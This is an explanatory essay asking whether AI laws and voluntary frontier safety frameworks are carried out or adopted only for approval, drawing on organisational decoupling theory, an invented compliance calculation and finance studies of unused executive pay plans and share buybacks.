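# Are AI laws and voluntary safety frameworks carried out, or only adopted for outside approval?

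## The question and the rules it concerns

Adoption without implementation means that a government passes a law, or a company publishes a policy, and then does little of what the text requires. In May 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive law on artificial intelligence (AI). Levi and Ghaemmaghami report in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) that the state repealed the law two years later, before it took effect.

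States and companies tend to get credit for a rule when they adopt it, before anything has changed in practice. Newspapers cover the vote or the launch, researchers who track AI policy add one to their count, and investors, voters or foreign governments start to see the adopter as responsible. Organisational scholars call this kind of acceptance legitimacy. Some adopters may want nothing else from the rule. Symbolic adoption means adopting a rule for the approval it brings, with little or no implementation. The question is how much AI law and company policy is adopted symbolically, and what distinguishes the rules that people carry out from those they do not.

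### Where a rule can stop

A rule has four stages to get through. Adoption is the formal act of passing the law, signing the commitment or publishing the framework. Activation means that the rule is in force and some body has the powers and staff to apply it. Compliance means that those under the rule do what it says. Effectiveness means that the rule achieves its purpose. "Implementation" covers activation and compliance.

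Activation is easy to overlook because it happens in budgets and appointments. For example, the European Union enacted its general AI law, the AI Act, in 2024, but national authorities do much of the checking, so every member state still had work to do. Euronews (2025) explained that each had to tell the European Commission by 2 August 2025 which authorities would police its market. Each also needed a national law that set the penalties and gave those authorities their powers.

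An invented town illustrates the stages. Its council wants fewer people to die in fires, so it votes that landlords must fit a smoke alarm in each of the town's 1,000 rented flats and that a housing inspector will check. The council may then never set a start date or never hire the inspector. If it does hire her, landlords may ignore her letters or put up an empty casing the day before she visits. Even if all 1,000 flats get a working alarm, deaths may not fall, because the town's fatal fires start in stairwells, which the rule doesn't cover.

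Organisation theorists would call the missing inspector and the empty casings policy-practice decoupling, where a formal policy exists but daily practice does not follow it. The stairwell fires illustrate means-ends decoupling, where people follow the policy but it doesn't achieve its purpose. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, a research review, treats means-ends decoupling as the puzzle of why organisations that spend heavily on compliance still fail to reach their goals.

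High compliance is weak evidence that a rule works. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, gives the example of the whaling treaties, which for most of their history set quotas at about what the industry wanted to catch. Compliance was nearly perfect, but almost nobody changed what they did. Conversely, most drivers break speed limits, but the limits still seem to slow traffic. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a standard of "reasonable" speed in the 1990s, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5% in the first months.

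In the invented town, likewise, if 950 flats had alarms before the vote and 960 have them afterwards, the inspector will report 96% compliance, although only ten more flats have alarms. In a neighbouring town where the number rose from 200 to 600, compliance is only 60%, but 400 more homes have an alarm. Attributing all 400 to the rule assumes that nothing else, such as a fall in the price of alarms, explains the rise. To measure the rule's effect, a researcher has to compare the result with what would have happened without the rule, which a compliance rate does not show.

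Raustiala counts a rule as effective if it produces the desired change in behaviour, because many other things affect the underlying problem. Environmental regulators have tried to track both the behaviour and the problem. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, separates intermediate outcomes (how the regulated firms behave) from final outcomes (the condition of the environment). In the town, alarms on ceilings are an intermediate outcome and fewer deaths are a final one. Final outcomes are especially hard to measure for advanced AI because some laws aim to prevent rare catastrophes, and a year without one is weak evidence that a law works.

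### Laws and voluntary undertakings

The question covers both binding laws and voluntary safety frameworks. A binding law applies to everyone within its scope and assigns an enforcement body to check compliance and penalise breaches. The EU AI Act is the broadest example. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is much narrower and covers software that employers use to select staff. A newer group of US state laws concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, New York's signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. These state laws address catastrophic harm, for which they set thresholds such as 50 or 100 deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

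Companies choose whether to make voluntary commitments and what those commitments cover. In 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House, among other things, to test their models before release. Twenty companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. Several developers have also published frontier safety frameworks. In such a framework, a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as help with making a biological weapon, and what it will do if it finds them. Activation here means giving a team inside the company the staff and authority to run the tests and hold back a release. Unless a law provides otherwise, no outside authority penalises a company that skips these steps, and the company can rewrite its framework when it likes.

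Laws and voluntary frameworks have begun to merge. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine texts: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from the AI company Anthropic. All nine call on developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess their models' risks and reduce them. The most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror what companies already did became law. California now legally requires a safety framework, which companies used to write by choice.

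As Raustiala's whaling example warns, when a law copies existing practice, compliance figures are likely to be good, but we learn little from them about what the law has changed. Such a law can still be useful, since it may stop companies from dropping a practice when competition intensifies. Evidence of this would be a company that wanted to drop the practice but didn't, which is hard to find.

When a company fails to follow a voluntary framework it published, the failure reflects on the company's own promise. With a law, a legislature adopts it, a government department puts it into effect, and private firms have to comply. If employers ignore a city's law, that is evidence about the employers, and about the city council only if the council could have paid for inspectors and chose not to, or wrote the law so that nobody could check compliance.

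### Measuring a gap and proving a motive

A researcher can often measure the gap between what a rule requires and what people do by listing the requirements and counting who meets them. Motive is harder to measure, because hardly anyone admits to having passed a law for show, and a politician who had passed one for show would give much the same speech as one who wanted it carried out.

A firm's silence is weak evidence of whether it complies with a law, as New York City's law on hiring software illustrates. Employers who use certain tools must post a yearly bias audit and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of employers under that law, lists seven reasons an investigator might find nothing. The employer may not use such a tool, or may use one and never have heard of the law. It may have decided that its tool falls outside the legal definition, which depends partly on how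 much weight its managers give to the software's score. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may be withholding a completed audit to limit its legal risk. It may have sent its notices by email or post, or put the documents on a page that is hard to find. Only the employer withholding an audit is plainly choosing to disobey. The term "null compliance" describes the investigator's position, in which an outsider cannot tell whether a silent firm is breaking the law or falls outside it.

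Evidence from inside an organisation helps show whether it carries out its policies, though the answer may be mixed. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. Firms under identical pressure separated policy from practice for different reasons, though they could look the same to outsiders. Where outsiders knew much less than managers did, managers acted deliberately, according to how they saw their own interests, which is the "faking it" of the title. Where outsiders made conflicting demands, the response depended on how far managers agreed about the situation. Crilly and colleagues call this "muddling through", because a gap between policy and practice opened without anyone planning it.

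Compliance is also hard to interpret. Raustiala notes that the former Soviet states complied perfectly with many environmental treaties after their economies collapsed, because lower output meant less pollution.

Few people who study AI rules can conduct hundreds of interviews inside the organisations concerned, so most measure the gap between rules and practice and infer the motive from its pattern. This works only as far as rival explanations predict different patterns. An adopter that mainly wants approval should do the parts outsiders can see, such as publishing the document, skimp on the parts they cannot, and try harder when someone checks. If the cause is lack of capacity, the gap should be widest where money and skilled staff are scarcest, and shrink when they arrive. A gap that comes from delay closes with time. If the cause is vague wording, compliance should be poor mainly in the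 vague clauses and decent elsewhere. People who have honestly changed their minds about a rule will tend to amend or repeal it openly and give reasons.

These patterns overlap. A government that wanted a law only for show could leave the enforcement body unfunded, and the result would look the same as a lack of capacity. To tell the two apart, it helps to know whether the government was short of money generally or funded its other bodies but not this one.

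Colorado, which passed an AI law in 2024, is a good test case. The state first moved the law's start from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block the law, the federal government moved to join the suit, and the state's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement. On 14 May the governor signed a narrower replacement, whose duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's record of the bill, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). These events don't show what legislators intended when they voted in 2024. The state had two years of credit for a law whose duties never took effect, which might suggest that they wanted only the credit. But pressure from industry and the federal government explains the repeal at least as well, and a legislature that wanted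 only credit could have kept the law and left it unenforced.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Statistical studies compare many companies or countries, such as those that announced a policy and those that did not. They can show whether announcing a policy is correlated with carrying it out. They are much worse at showing why, because organisations that announce policies often differ in size, wealth and public exposure from those that don't. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning treatment at random. If a researcher randomly chooses which firms are inspected, any later difference between those firms and the rest comes from the inspections or from chance. But few governments will let a researcher choose at random who has to obey a law, so experiments cover only a small part of the subject.

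Case histories follow one law or reform from proposal to result. They give the most direct evidence of motive, because internal papers and the order of events can show what people knew when they acted. But researchers tend to pick cases in which something striking happened, so even many case histories are weak evidence of how common a pattern is.

Surveys and interviews can reveal practices that never appear on a website. But they rely on people to report their own compliance, which *Validity Concerns about Self-Reported Surveys on Rule Compliance* (2021) treats as a threat to the whole method. Asking victims instead does not fully solve the problem. Benjamin van Rooij and Melissa Rorie, in *How Can We Tell Whether Compliance Programs Work?* (2021), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, point out that victims of corporate offences often do not know they are victims, as when a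 price-fixing ring raises prices. A job applicant screened out by a biased program may not know it either.

In an audit, an outsider checks whether what the text of a rule requires is there. This gives a reliable count of those who visibly comply, but where null compliance is possible, it can't count those who break the rule. Scorecards grade companies against a list of criteria, often using what the companies have published. A firm that does careful work but publishes little about it will score badly, and one that writes well about its work may score better than it deserves.

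Official records (budgets, staff numbers, inspection reports, fines) are the best source on activation, but they can badly mislead on compliance. A year without fines could mean that a town's landlords obeyed the rules or that the town had no inspector. Criminologists call the offences that never reach the record the "dark figure". Van Rooij and Rorie see the same problem in regulators' data, because businesses tidy up before an inspection and are unlikely to include serious breaches when they report their own. Some regulated parties falsify their reports outright, as the Soviet Union did with its whale catches to look compliant. Companies' internal data are more likely to record training sessions and safety spending accurately than misconduct, so they measure the effort a company puts into compliance but not whether anyone complied. Van Rooij and Rorie recommend that researchers observe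 people at work and compare what they see with the data, but they concede that companies seldom give academics that kind of access.

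## Why an organisation or a state adopts rules it does not carry out

By the 1970s, a generation of sociological research had found that people in organisations often ignore the official rules. This was hard to reconcile with the standard theory, which held that organisations write rules and draw up organisation charts because these are the most efficient way to coordinate complicated work. If the rules didn't coordinate the work, it was unclear why organisations kept adding more.

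### Rules as ceremony

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, proposed that organisations add rules because outsiders expect them. They distinguish an organisation's formal structure (its departments, job titles and written policies) from its people's daily work. Modern societies share ideas about which parts a proper organisation should have, such as a safety department or a personnel office. Meyer and Rowan call these ideas myths because people take them for granted without checking whether they work in a particular case, though some may still be sound.

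An organisation that has the rules and staff expected of it gains legitimacy, which brings money, support and a better chance of survival, whether or not anyone enforces the rules or uses the staff's work. An organisation without them looks negligent. For example, a firm needs No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, even if nobody enforces them. It may also employ economists whose analyses nobody reads. If a plan fails, managers can point to the analyses to show that they made the decision properly.

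These rules can be hard to work by. A general rule often fits a particular case badly, as when the government's curriculum doesn't suit a school's pupils, and rules from different outsiders may contradict each other. An organisation could refuse the rules, but it would lose the support they bring. Admitting that they don't fit its work would have much the same result. It could promise to reform, but that concedes that its present arrangements are inadequate. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations tend to decouple instead, which means they keep the formal structure without making the work follow it.

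Decoupling lasts because few people look closely. Managers delegate to professionals and assume the professionals are doing their jobs. Goals become vague and data on results disappear from view. A hospital, for example, counts the patients it treats and pays less attention to how many it cures. Inspection would undermine the assumption of good faith, so organisations keep it rare or treat it as a formality. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments often cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, because relations based on credentials are more stable than those based on inspection.

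Nobody has to lie for an organisation to adopt rules it does not carry out. Meyer and Rowan argue that displays of confidence commit people to making things work informally, and may be the best way to get their best efforts. They took no position on whether society is worse off as a result. They illustrated their theory with examples, mostly from American schools, hospitals and firms, but left testing it to others.

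The theory predicts that gaps between rules and practice are more likely where results are hard to judge. Customers can examine each car that a factory makes, so a car maker cannot survive on ceremony alone. It is much harder to discredit a school by examining its graduates. Rules meant to prevent a rare AI catastrophe are also hard to judge by their results, so if Meyer and Rowan are right, these rules are especially prone to decoupling.

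### Where the pressure comes from

DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked why organisations in the same field become so alike. They called this process isomorphism and described three pressures that cause it. Coercive pressure comes from those on whom an organisation depends. AcaWiki's summary of the paper, *The iron cage revisited*, gives government mandates and suppliers' requirements as examples. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, when an organisation that doesn't know what to do copies one that seems more legitimate or successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members share ideas of good practice.

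DiMaggio and Powell had seen all three pressures to conform at work in the New York public television station WNET. Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* recounts that the station depended on government money, which the Reagan administration had cut, so it had reason to conform to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. Consultants were also advising the station, and staff who move between employers bring the same habits to each one.

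Whether a rule is carried out probably depends partly on where the pressure to adopt it came from. A government that imposes a rule can send someone to check compliance, though it may not do so. A copied rule comes with no such check, and whoever copies it may not know what made the original work. For example, a legislature can quickly copy the text of another state's AI bill, but it doesn't gain that state's inspectors. Such copying closely resembles what development scholars call isomorphic mimicry, in which governments imitate foreign institutions.

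Similarity alone, however, is poor evidence that rules were adopted for show. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review by Boxenbaum and Jonsson, treats the claim that similar structures spread between organisations as separate from the claim that the organisations' work does not follow those structures (decoupling). The nine AI texts all call for a safety framework, but their drafters may have copied each other to look responsible, or may have agreed that a framework is a good idea.

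### When the law does not define compliance

A firm can also satisfy a law on paper by deciding what the law means. The sociologist Lauren Edelman made this argument in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, a 1992 article on American civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act prohibited discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. But it did not clearly define "discrimination", according to *Organizations and Law*, Talking About Organizations' podcast episode on Edelman's work. Employers had to work out what the word meant and how to measure their own compliance.

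In Edelman's account, employers responded by creating visible structures, such as an equal-opportunity office, that came to be seen as signs of compliance. An employer that opens a complaints office, writes a policy and trains its managers can show all this to an investigator, whether or not it hires and promotes more fairly than before. An auditor who checks the employer against its own policy may find nothing wrong. The employer may also believe that it obeys the law, unlike a firm that hides a known breach.

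Employers under New York City's law on hiring software also judge for themselves whether their tools fall within the legal definition. A legislature may write vaguely because its members disagreed, because the technology is changing or because it wanted to spare industry, and the text alone doesn't show which. How firms respond once the rule is clarified is more informative. If vagueness is the main obstacle, precise guidance or a court ruling should improve compliance fairly quickly, at least among firms that were trying to obey.

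### Following the rule and missing its purpose

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, thought scholars had paid too much attention to policies that organisations ignore. Growing demands for transparency and accountability make such policies harder to ignore. Policy-practice decoupling, in which organisations adopt policies but don't carry them out, therefore gives way to means-ends decoupling, in which they carry out policies that have little connection to the intended results. Bromley and Powell consider means-ends decoupling more common and more consequential.

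They expect it where nobody can easily tell whether the means produce the end. An organisation under pressure to monitor its work will then monitor what it can count. It adds staff and procedures for counting, goes through repeated reforms and diverts resources from its main purpose.

One example comes from *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024), a multi-year study of a development charity given the pseudonym TDO. Donors were concerned about how charities managed aid, so TDO's head office in Britain began counting the people who benefited from its projects. Its Asian office took the count seriously. Staff dropped small experimental projects and repeated old ones that added a few thousand beneficiaries each, and they avoided advocacy because its beneficiaries were hard to count. The number of toilets went up, but there was hardly any evidence that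 people's health improved. The director for Asia called it a success "in the books" and a failure for the staff.

Inspectors can make people follow a rule, but if the rule measures the wrong thing, enforcing it will direct effort to the wrong work. An AI company that must run a fixed list of tests might spend its safety budget on those tests and neglect a danger that none of them covers. Whether stricter checks help therefore depends on how closely the required action is tied to the intended result, which an enforcement record does not show.

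### Policymakers who may not mean what they say

Ramoglou and colleagues dispute the assumption in the theories above that whoever makes a rule wants people to follow it. They argue that policymakers sometimes promote a practice while silently expecting others to adopt it only for appearance, which they call "the institutional game".

TDO's British director said he had introduced the beneficiary count only to give supporters a sense of the charity's scale. He knew it was a poor measure of the work, and he was frustrated that some staff treated counting as the most important thing. On this reading, the Asian office went wrong by obeying an instruction that the director had meant to be ceremonial. The office lacked the shared background to understand this without being told.

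The wording of an instruction doesn't show what its author wants. A manager who calls a measure essential may believe in it and want staff to use it. Another may doubt the measure but want it used anyway, or may not care what staff do. A manager who adopts it only for outside approval doubts it and expects staff to keep it away from their real work. Ramoglou and colleagues suggest looking at sanctions. The pressure to comply is real if a penalty clearly depends on performance, or if a failure to comply has already led to punishment.

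The evidence for this theory is thin. It comes from one charity, whose director explained himself after the policy had gone badly, when he had a reason to say he had never meant it seriously. Ramoglou and colleagues also limit their argument to accounting and auditing practices that turn organisational life into numbers. They exclude ethical commitments such as respect for human rights, so it would be a stretch to apply their theory to every AI law. But it does apply to some legal requirements, such as audits that reduce fairness to a few ratios. It also means that firms that do little about a law may have understood the legislature correctly, because creating duties without giving anyone the job of checking them gives firms some reason to think the legislature doesn't expect much.

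### A calculation with invented figures

In most of these theories, an organisation or state weighs the approval it gains by adopting a rule against the cost of carrying it out. The figures in this illustration are invented and could be in millions of dollars.

A company is considering a voluntary safety standard. Adopting the standard brings approval worth L = 10 and costs a = 1 for drafting and publicity. Carrying it out costs a further c = 6 and returns b = 1 in direct benefits, such as fewer accidents. If the company adopts the standard but doesn't carry it out, outsiders expose it with probability p. Exposure costs F = 20 in penalties, lost customers and lost trust. The company's expected gains are:

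- adopting for show: L − a − pF = 9 − 20p
- adopting and carrying out: L − a − c + b = 4
- not adopting: 0

L and a are the same whether the company carries out the standard or only pretends to, so they cancel when it compares the two options. Carrying out the standard is better for the company only if pF is greater than c − b, so p must exceed (c − b)/F = 5/20 = 0.25. Approval has no effect on this threshold. More public praise for adopters would attract more companies to the standard but would not make any of them more likely to carry it out.

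Suppose 1,000 such companies adopt the standard, and an inspector chooses companies at random, visits each at most once a year and always recognises a pretence. The companies will carry out the standard only if they expect more than 250 inspections a year. If the inspector recognises only half of the pretences, they must expect more than 500. Penalties are just as important. If a company lost only 5 by being exposed, the threshold probability of exposure would be 1, so even a company certain of exposure would gain nothing by complying.

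Stricter enforcement can also drive companies away from a standard. If carrying out the standard costs 15, a company that does so loses 5. With p at 0.5, a company that only pretends to carry it out loses 1. Since it would lose either way, the company does best to drop the standard.

| Cost of carrying out (c) | Chance of exposure (p) | Adopt for show | Adopt and carry out | Don't adopt | Best choice |
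|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1 | 7 | 4 | 0 | Adopt for show |
| 6 | 0.5 | −1 | 4 | 0 | Carry out |
| 15 | 0.1 | 7 | −5 | 0 | Adopt for show |
| 15 | 0.5 | −1 | −5 | 0 | Don't adopt |

At a cost of 15, no amount of inspection would make this company carry out the standard, because the approval and benefits are worth less than the work. The limit is a cost of L − a + b = 10. In a group of companies with different costs, raising p to 0.5 would make those with costs below 10 carry out the standard and those with costs above 10 leave. Stricter enforcement could therefore increase both implementation and withdrawal.

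A company can easily withdraw from a voluntary framework by rewriting its own document. To get out of a binding law, it would have to leave the market, change its product so that the law no longer covers it, or lobby for repeal. These are all harder, so companies should withdraw less often from legal duties than from voluntary ones at the same level of enforcement.

Some organisations carry out a practice without adopting a formal policy on it. In *Decoupling in a Different Way*, Desai (2026) studied community policing in a national panel of American police agencies. Agencies that used community policing practices more often were more likely to have a formal policy on them, but this link was weaker where agencies faced competing outside pressures. Desai argues that this is because a written policy raises expectations and makes a practice harder to drop. Similarly, a company might test its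 AI models carefully but publish no safety framework.

The calculation is a simplification, because companies often carry out only part of a rule and rarely know p. It also assumes that managers calculate, whereas Meyer and Rowan describe people who adopt the expected structures because they take them for granted.

A study by Crilly and colleagues suggests that managers' view of the benefits affects whether a company carries out its policies. All 17 multinationals in the study had adopted policies on social responsibility, and the researchers matched companies of similar size and industry that differed in how far they implemented them. Two were food companies, in a sector where outsiders rated firms more generously than a specialist rating agency's scores justified, so either could have got credit for policies it did not carry out. One applied the same standards in all its units, while the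 other had a health, safety and environmental system in half of its units and carried out few audits.

Managers at the first company mostly described social responsibility as a source of business, while those at the second mostly described it as a way to reduce risks and costs. In the calculation, this means the first company expected a larger b. But managers may emphasise the benefits of this work because their company already does it, so the expected benefits may not be what led the company to do it.

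### Promises that come to bind the speaker

A promise made for approval may become harder to ignore over time. *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), by Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, argues that a gap between what a company says about corporate social responsibility (CSR) and what it does can stimulate improvement. When a company announces a goal it hasn't met, its employees and critics can quote that goal to press for change.

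The same three scholars developed the idea in *Talk-action Dynamics* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2021), using speech act theory, the study of what people do by speaking. They treat a public promise as an act in itself, even if nobody honours it, because it commits the speaker. Whether anything follows depends on how others respond, which the speaker cannot control. The scholars set aside the question of sincerity, since a spokesperson's state of mind is hard to establish and doesn't decide whether the statement has effects. On this view, it may be more useful to ask who has held a company to its promise than whether the company meant it at the start.

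Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012), in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, looked for this process in the Equator Principles, a standard for banks that finance large projects. They followed the stories that banks and their observers told about the standard as it moved from formal adoption towards wider acceptance. "Moral entrapment" means that a bank can find it hard to back away from a principle it has publicly endorsed. Interviews by the researcher Lisa Koep with people working on corporate responsibility in Britain, Ireland and the United States give the general idea some support. Emerald Publishing reports that one executive described public statements to her as a "commitment device".

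In the calculation, this would mean that p and F rise after adoption, as critics learn what the company promised and employees come to expect it. A company that adopted a standard for show when p was 0.1 would start carrying it out once p passed 0.25. But if its costs were 15, the same pressure would make it withdraw the promise.

A company can use this argument to excuse any gap between its rules and its practice, because it can always claim that practice will catch up. Meyer and Rowan saw promised reform as only a partial solution for the organisation, since it admits that the present structure is inadequate, but a company may be content with a partial solution for years. The argument can be tested only if somebody sets a date by which practice should have changed.

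### Gaps that nobody planned

An adopter may be unable to do what it promised. A state may not have the money for inspectors, or the engineers it needs may earn several times a civil servant's salary. This explanation is strongest when the adopter tried and fell short, and weaker when it knew as it adopted the rules that it couldn't pay, because it then accepted credit for something it had no means of doing.

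Delay is also normal, because officials need months or years to write guidance, hire staff and set up procedures. A study done soon after adoption will therefore find a gap even if everyone intends to carry out the rules. If there is a published timetable, a missed deadline is better evidence of trouble than the passage of time alone.

People may also learn that a rule was a mistake. Suppose that p is 0.5 and a company expects the safety standard to cost 6. It starts to carry out the standard, discovers that the real cost is 15 and withdraws. Another company knew from the start that the cost was 15, pretended while p was 0.1 and withdrew when p rose to 0.5. The two companies may give the same reasons for withdrawing, but their financial records would differ because only the first spent money on carrying out the standard.

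Muddling through, the unplanned gap that Crilly and colleagues described, starts when head office adopts a policy, outsiders disagree about what it should involve, and each unit finds its own answer. Good solutions may not spread to other units. In the technology industry, outsiders disagreed about firms' responsibilities but knew enough about the firms that neither of two similar companies could easily have bluffed. The company whose managers largely agreed on what it owed society implemented its policies extensively, while the one whose managers disagreed implemented little.

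### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different expectations about where gaps appear and what closes them.

| Explanation | Where the gap should appear | What should close it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption for approval | In duties that outsiders cannot easily see | More checks and larger penalties, unless the adopter withdraws |
| Vague law | In clauses that leave key terms undefined | Guidance or court rulings |
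| Policymakers who expect only ceremony | In duties with no penalty attached | A first real penalty |
| Lack of capacity | In costly or technical duties, visible or not | Money, training and staff |
| Delay | In all duties at first, and most in those that take longest to set up | Time |
| Learning that the rule was a mistake | In duties that the adopter tried and then dropped | A better rule, or open repeal |
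| Muddling through | In some units of an organisation and not others | Agreement among managers |
| Promises that come to bind | Widest just after the promise | Critics and employees who keep quoting it |

Means-ends decoupling is missing from the table because it leaves no gap between the rule and what people do.

Several rows predict the same behaviour in ordinary conditions, so the most useful evidence comes from changing only one condition. If a city starts inspecting employers without giving them money or clearer instructions, and the employers comply within weeks, they probably had the capacity all along. If they are inspected and fined but still fail, lack of capacity or a vague rule becomes a more likely explanation. With a grant for compliance staff, an adopter held back by cost should improve even if nobody checks, while one that wanted only approval has little reason to spend the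 money on duties that no outsider sees.

A government that pays for food inspectors but not for an AI regulator may have passed its AI law for show, or it may think that AI matters less than food safety. Its budget alone does not show which. Records from before the vote can help, such as a cost estimate that the legislature saw and chose not to fund.

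## Statistical studies of companies that announced a policy

Some of the best evidence on whether companies do what they announce comes from finance and pollution control, where researchers can compare what hundreds of companies promised with measures of what they did, such as how many shares they bought. None of these studies concerns AI, but they test whether outsiders reward a company for a policy it never uses, and whether companies follow through more often when somebody is watching.

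### Pay plans that companies never used

During the 1980s, large investors pressed American companies to make chief executives more accountable to shareholders. Many boards responded by adopting a long-term incentive plan, which pays executives for meeting performance targets over three to six years. Adopting a plan does not change anyone's pay until the board makes grants under it. A grant entitles an executive to shares or cash if the company meets the targets.

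*The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) studied 408 large and medium-sized US companies, which adopted 197 new pay plans between 1985 and 1991. For 102 of these plans (52%), the company announced no grants, either with the plan or later in the study. When companies did make grants, they averaged 26% of total pay.

Westphal and Zajac measured approval using share prices around the day each company mailed shareholders the document describing the plan. They calculated the excess return, which is how much more a share gained than expected from comparable shares over the same days.

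| Period around the mailing | Average excess return, plan used | Average excess return, plan never used |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1.85% | 2.13% |
| 11 days | 2.12% | 1.79% |
| 31 days | 0.86% | 1.15% |
| 390 days | 1.59% | 1.96% |

Investors rewarded unused plans about as much as used ones. In the earlier calculation with invented figures, this would mean that a company gained the full approval (L) by adopting a plan and lost nothing noticeable by not using it.

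A company's explanation of its plan made more difference than whether it used the plan. In about half the cases, the company told shareholders that the plan would align the chief executive's interests with theirs. Unused plans with this explanation brought an average gain of 2.83% over two days, compared with 1.37% for unused plans without it.

Adopting a plan also seems to have reduced pressure for other reforms. In the three years after adopting one, companies were less likely to split the jobs of chief executive and board chair between two people, and they added fewer outside directors relative to insiders. Both results held even when the plan was never used, so a chief executive who disliked supervision could benefit from an unused plan, even apart from its effect on the share price.

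The weak point is Westphal and Zajac's assumption that investors at the time did not realise that a plan without immediate grants would never have any. Companies normally announced their first grants in the same document as the plan, so a careful reader could see when a plan came without any. Investors who expected grants later were wrong, but their expectation was reasonable. Others may have taken the plan as a sign that the board was paying more attention to shareholders in general.

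The 390-day figure helps a little, because the gain had not disappeared by then, even though the next year's document had again shown no grants. But so much else affects a share price in a year that an average gain of 2% is weak evidence. The study is therefore better evidence that approval followed adoption than that companies deceived anyone.

### Share buybacks that companies announced but did not complete

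In a buyback, a company buys its own shares from shareholders for cash. The board announces the most shares the company may buy, or the most it may spend, but the company does not have to buy any. Share prices usually rise on the announcement, because investors take it as a sign that managers think the shares are underpriced, or that managers will return spare cash to shareholders instead of wasting it.

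Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, followed share buybacks at 412 large and medium-sized US companies over six years. Buybacks had become fashionable, and the companies adopted 544 programmes between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. In each year of a programme, companies bought on average 9% of the shares they could still have bought under it. At that rate, a company would have completed about 38% of its programme after five years.

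They then asked which companies bought least. One factor was the chief executive's power over the board, for which they combined four measures:

- how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors
- how much of the board had joined after the chief executive took over
- whether the chief executive also chaired the board
- how many shares the directors owned, since directors with large holdings have more influence and more reason to use it

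Companies with more powerful chief executives bought back fewer shares. Westphal and Zajac argue that a buyback uses up cash that managers would like to control themselves, for example to expand the company. An independent board can insist that managers carry out the buyback they announced.

The effect was small, however. If power rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much companies differ, purchases fell by about 0.4 percentage points a year from the average of 9 percent.

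Ties between boards had a larger effect. Many directors sit on more than one board, so they can see what happens when another company announces a programme and doesn't carry it out. A company whose directors also sat at firms that had bought nothing would buy about 2 percentage points less a year than one whose directors sat at firms that had completed their buybacks. The difference would be about 3.5 points if the first company's chief executive was unusually powerful. Indirect ties, in which two companies each had a director on the board of the same bank, had a similar effect.

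Experience with one policy seems to have affected how companies carried out another. Companies bought back fewer shares if they had left an incentive plan of their own unused, or had board ties to firms that had done so. People who have seen a company go unpunished for not carrying out one announced policy may expect the same with the next.

Nobody observed directors passing on this lesson, though, and companies that share directors may resemble each other in ways that also affect buybacks. Westphal and Zajac adjusted for industry, size, debt, profits and several other differences, but could not adjust for everything. Not buying may also be good management, because a company might need the money for an unexpected project or find that its shares have become expensive. Westphal and Zajac reply that such events are random and so should not be more common at companies with powerful chief executives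 or particular board ties. That is plausible for a lawsuit, but less so for business strategy, which a powerful chief executive heavily influences.

Companies with more of their shares in the hands of pension funds, banks and other large investors bought back less stock, although these investors had done most to demand buyback programmes. Westphal and Zajac suggest that an announcement satisfied large investors more easily because they cared about the formal signs of good management and found it hard to sell their holdings. Outside pressure may therefore not lead to implementation unless someone also checks that the policy is carried out.

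### When companies had to report what they bought

Until 2004, US companies did not have to disclose how many shares they bought back under a programme. A rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, took effect in December 2003. It requires companies to state in their quarterly reports how many shares they bought each month, at what average price, and how much of the programme remains, but it does not require them to buy any.

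Simkovic's *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* tracked 365 share repurchase programmes that companies announced in 2004. After 20 months, companies had completed about 80% of the average programme. Stephens and Weisbach had earlier estimated 62.6% after a similar time for programmes from 1981 to 1990. Simkovic concludes that the disclosure rule worked.

The rise fits the theory of symbolic adoption, but a before-and-after comparison can only suggest a cause. The rule applied to all listed companies at once, so there was no exempt group of them to use as a comparison in 2004. Anything else that changed between the 1980s and 2004 might explain the rise. For example, companies buy back shares partly to supply employees who hold stock options, which Simkovic considers probably the most important reason for buybacks. If more employees were using options by 2004,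 companies would have bought more shares even without the rule.

The two figures also come from different methods. Simkovic counted purchases from companies' own mandatory reports. Stephens and Weisbach had no such reports, so they estimated purchases from the fall in a company's share count. Their method misses shares that a company buys and passes to employees in the same month, which makes the older programmes look less complete than they were. They also took announcements from the *Wall Street Journal*, while Simkovic used a commercial database that includes smaller firms.

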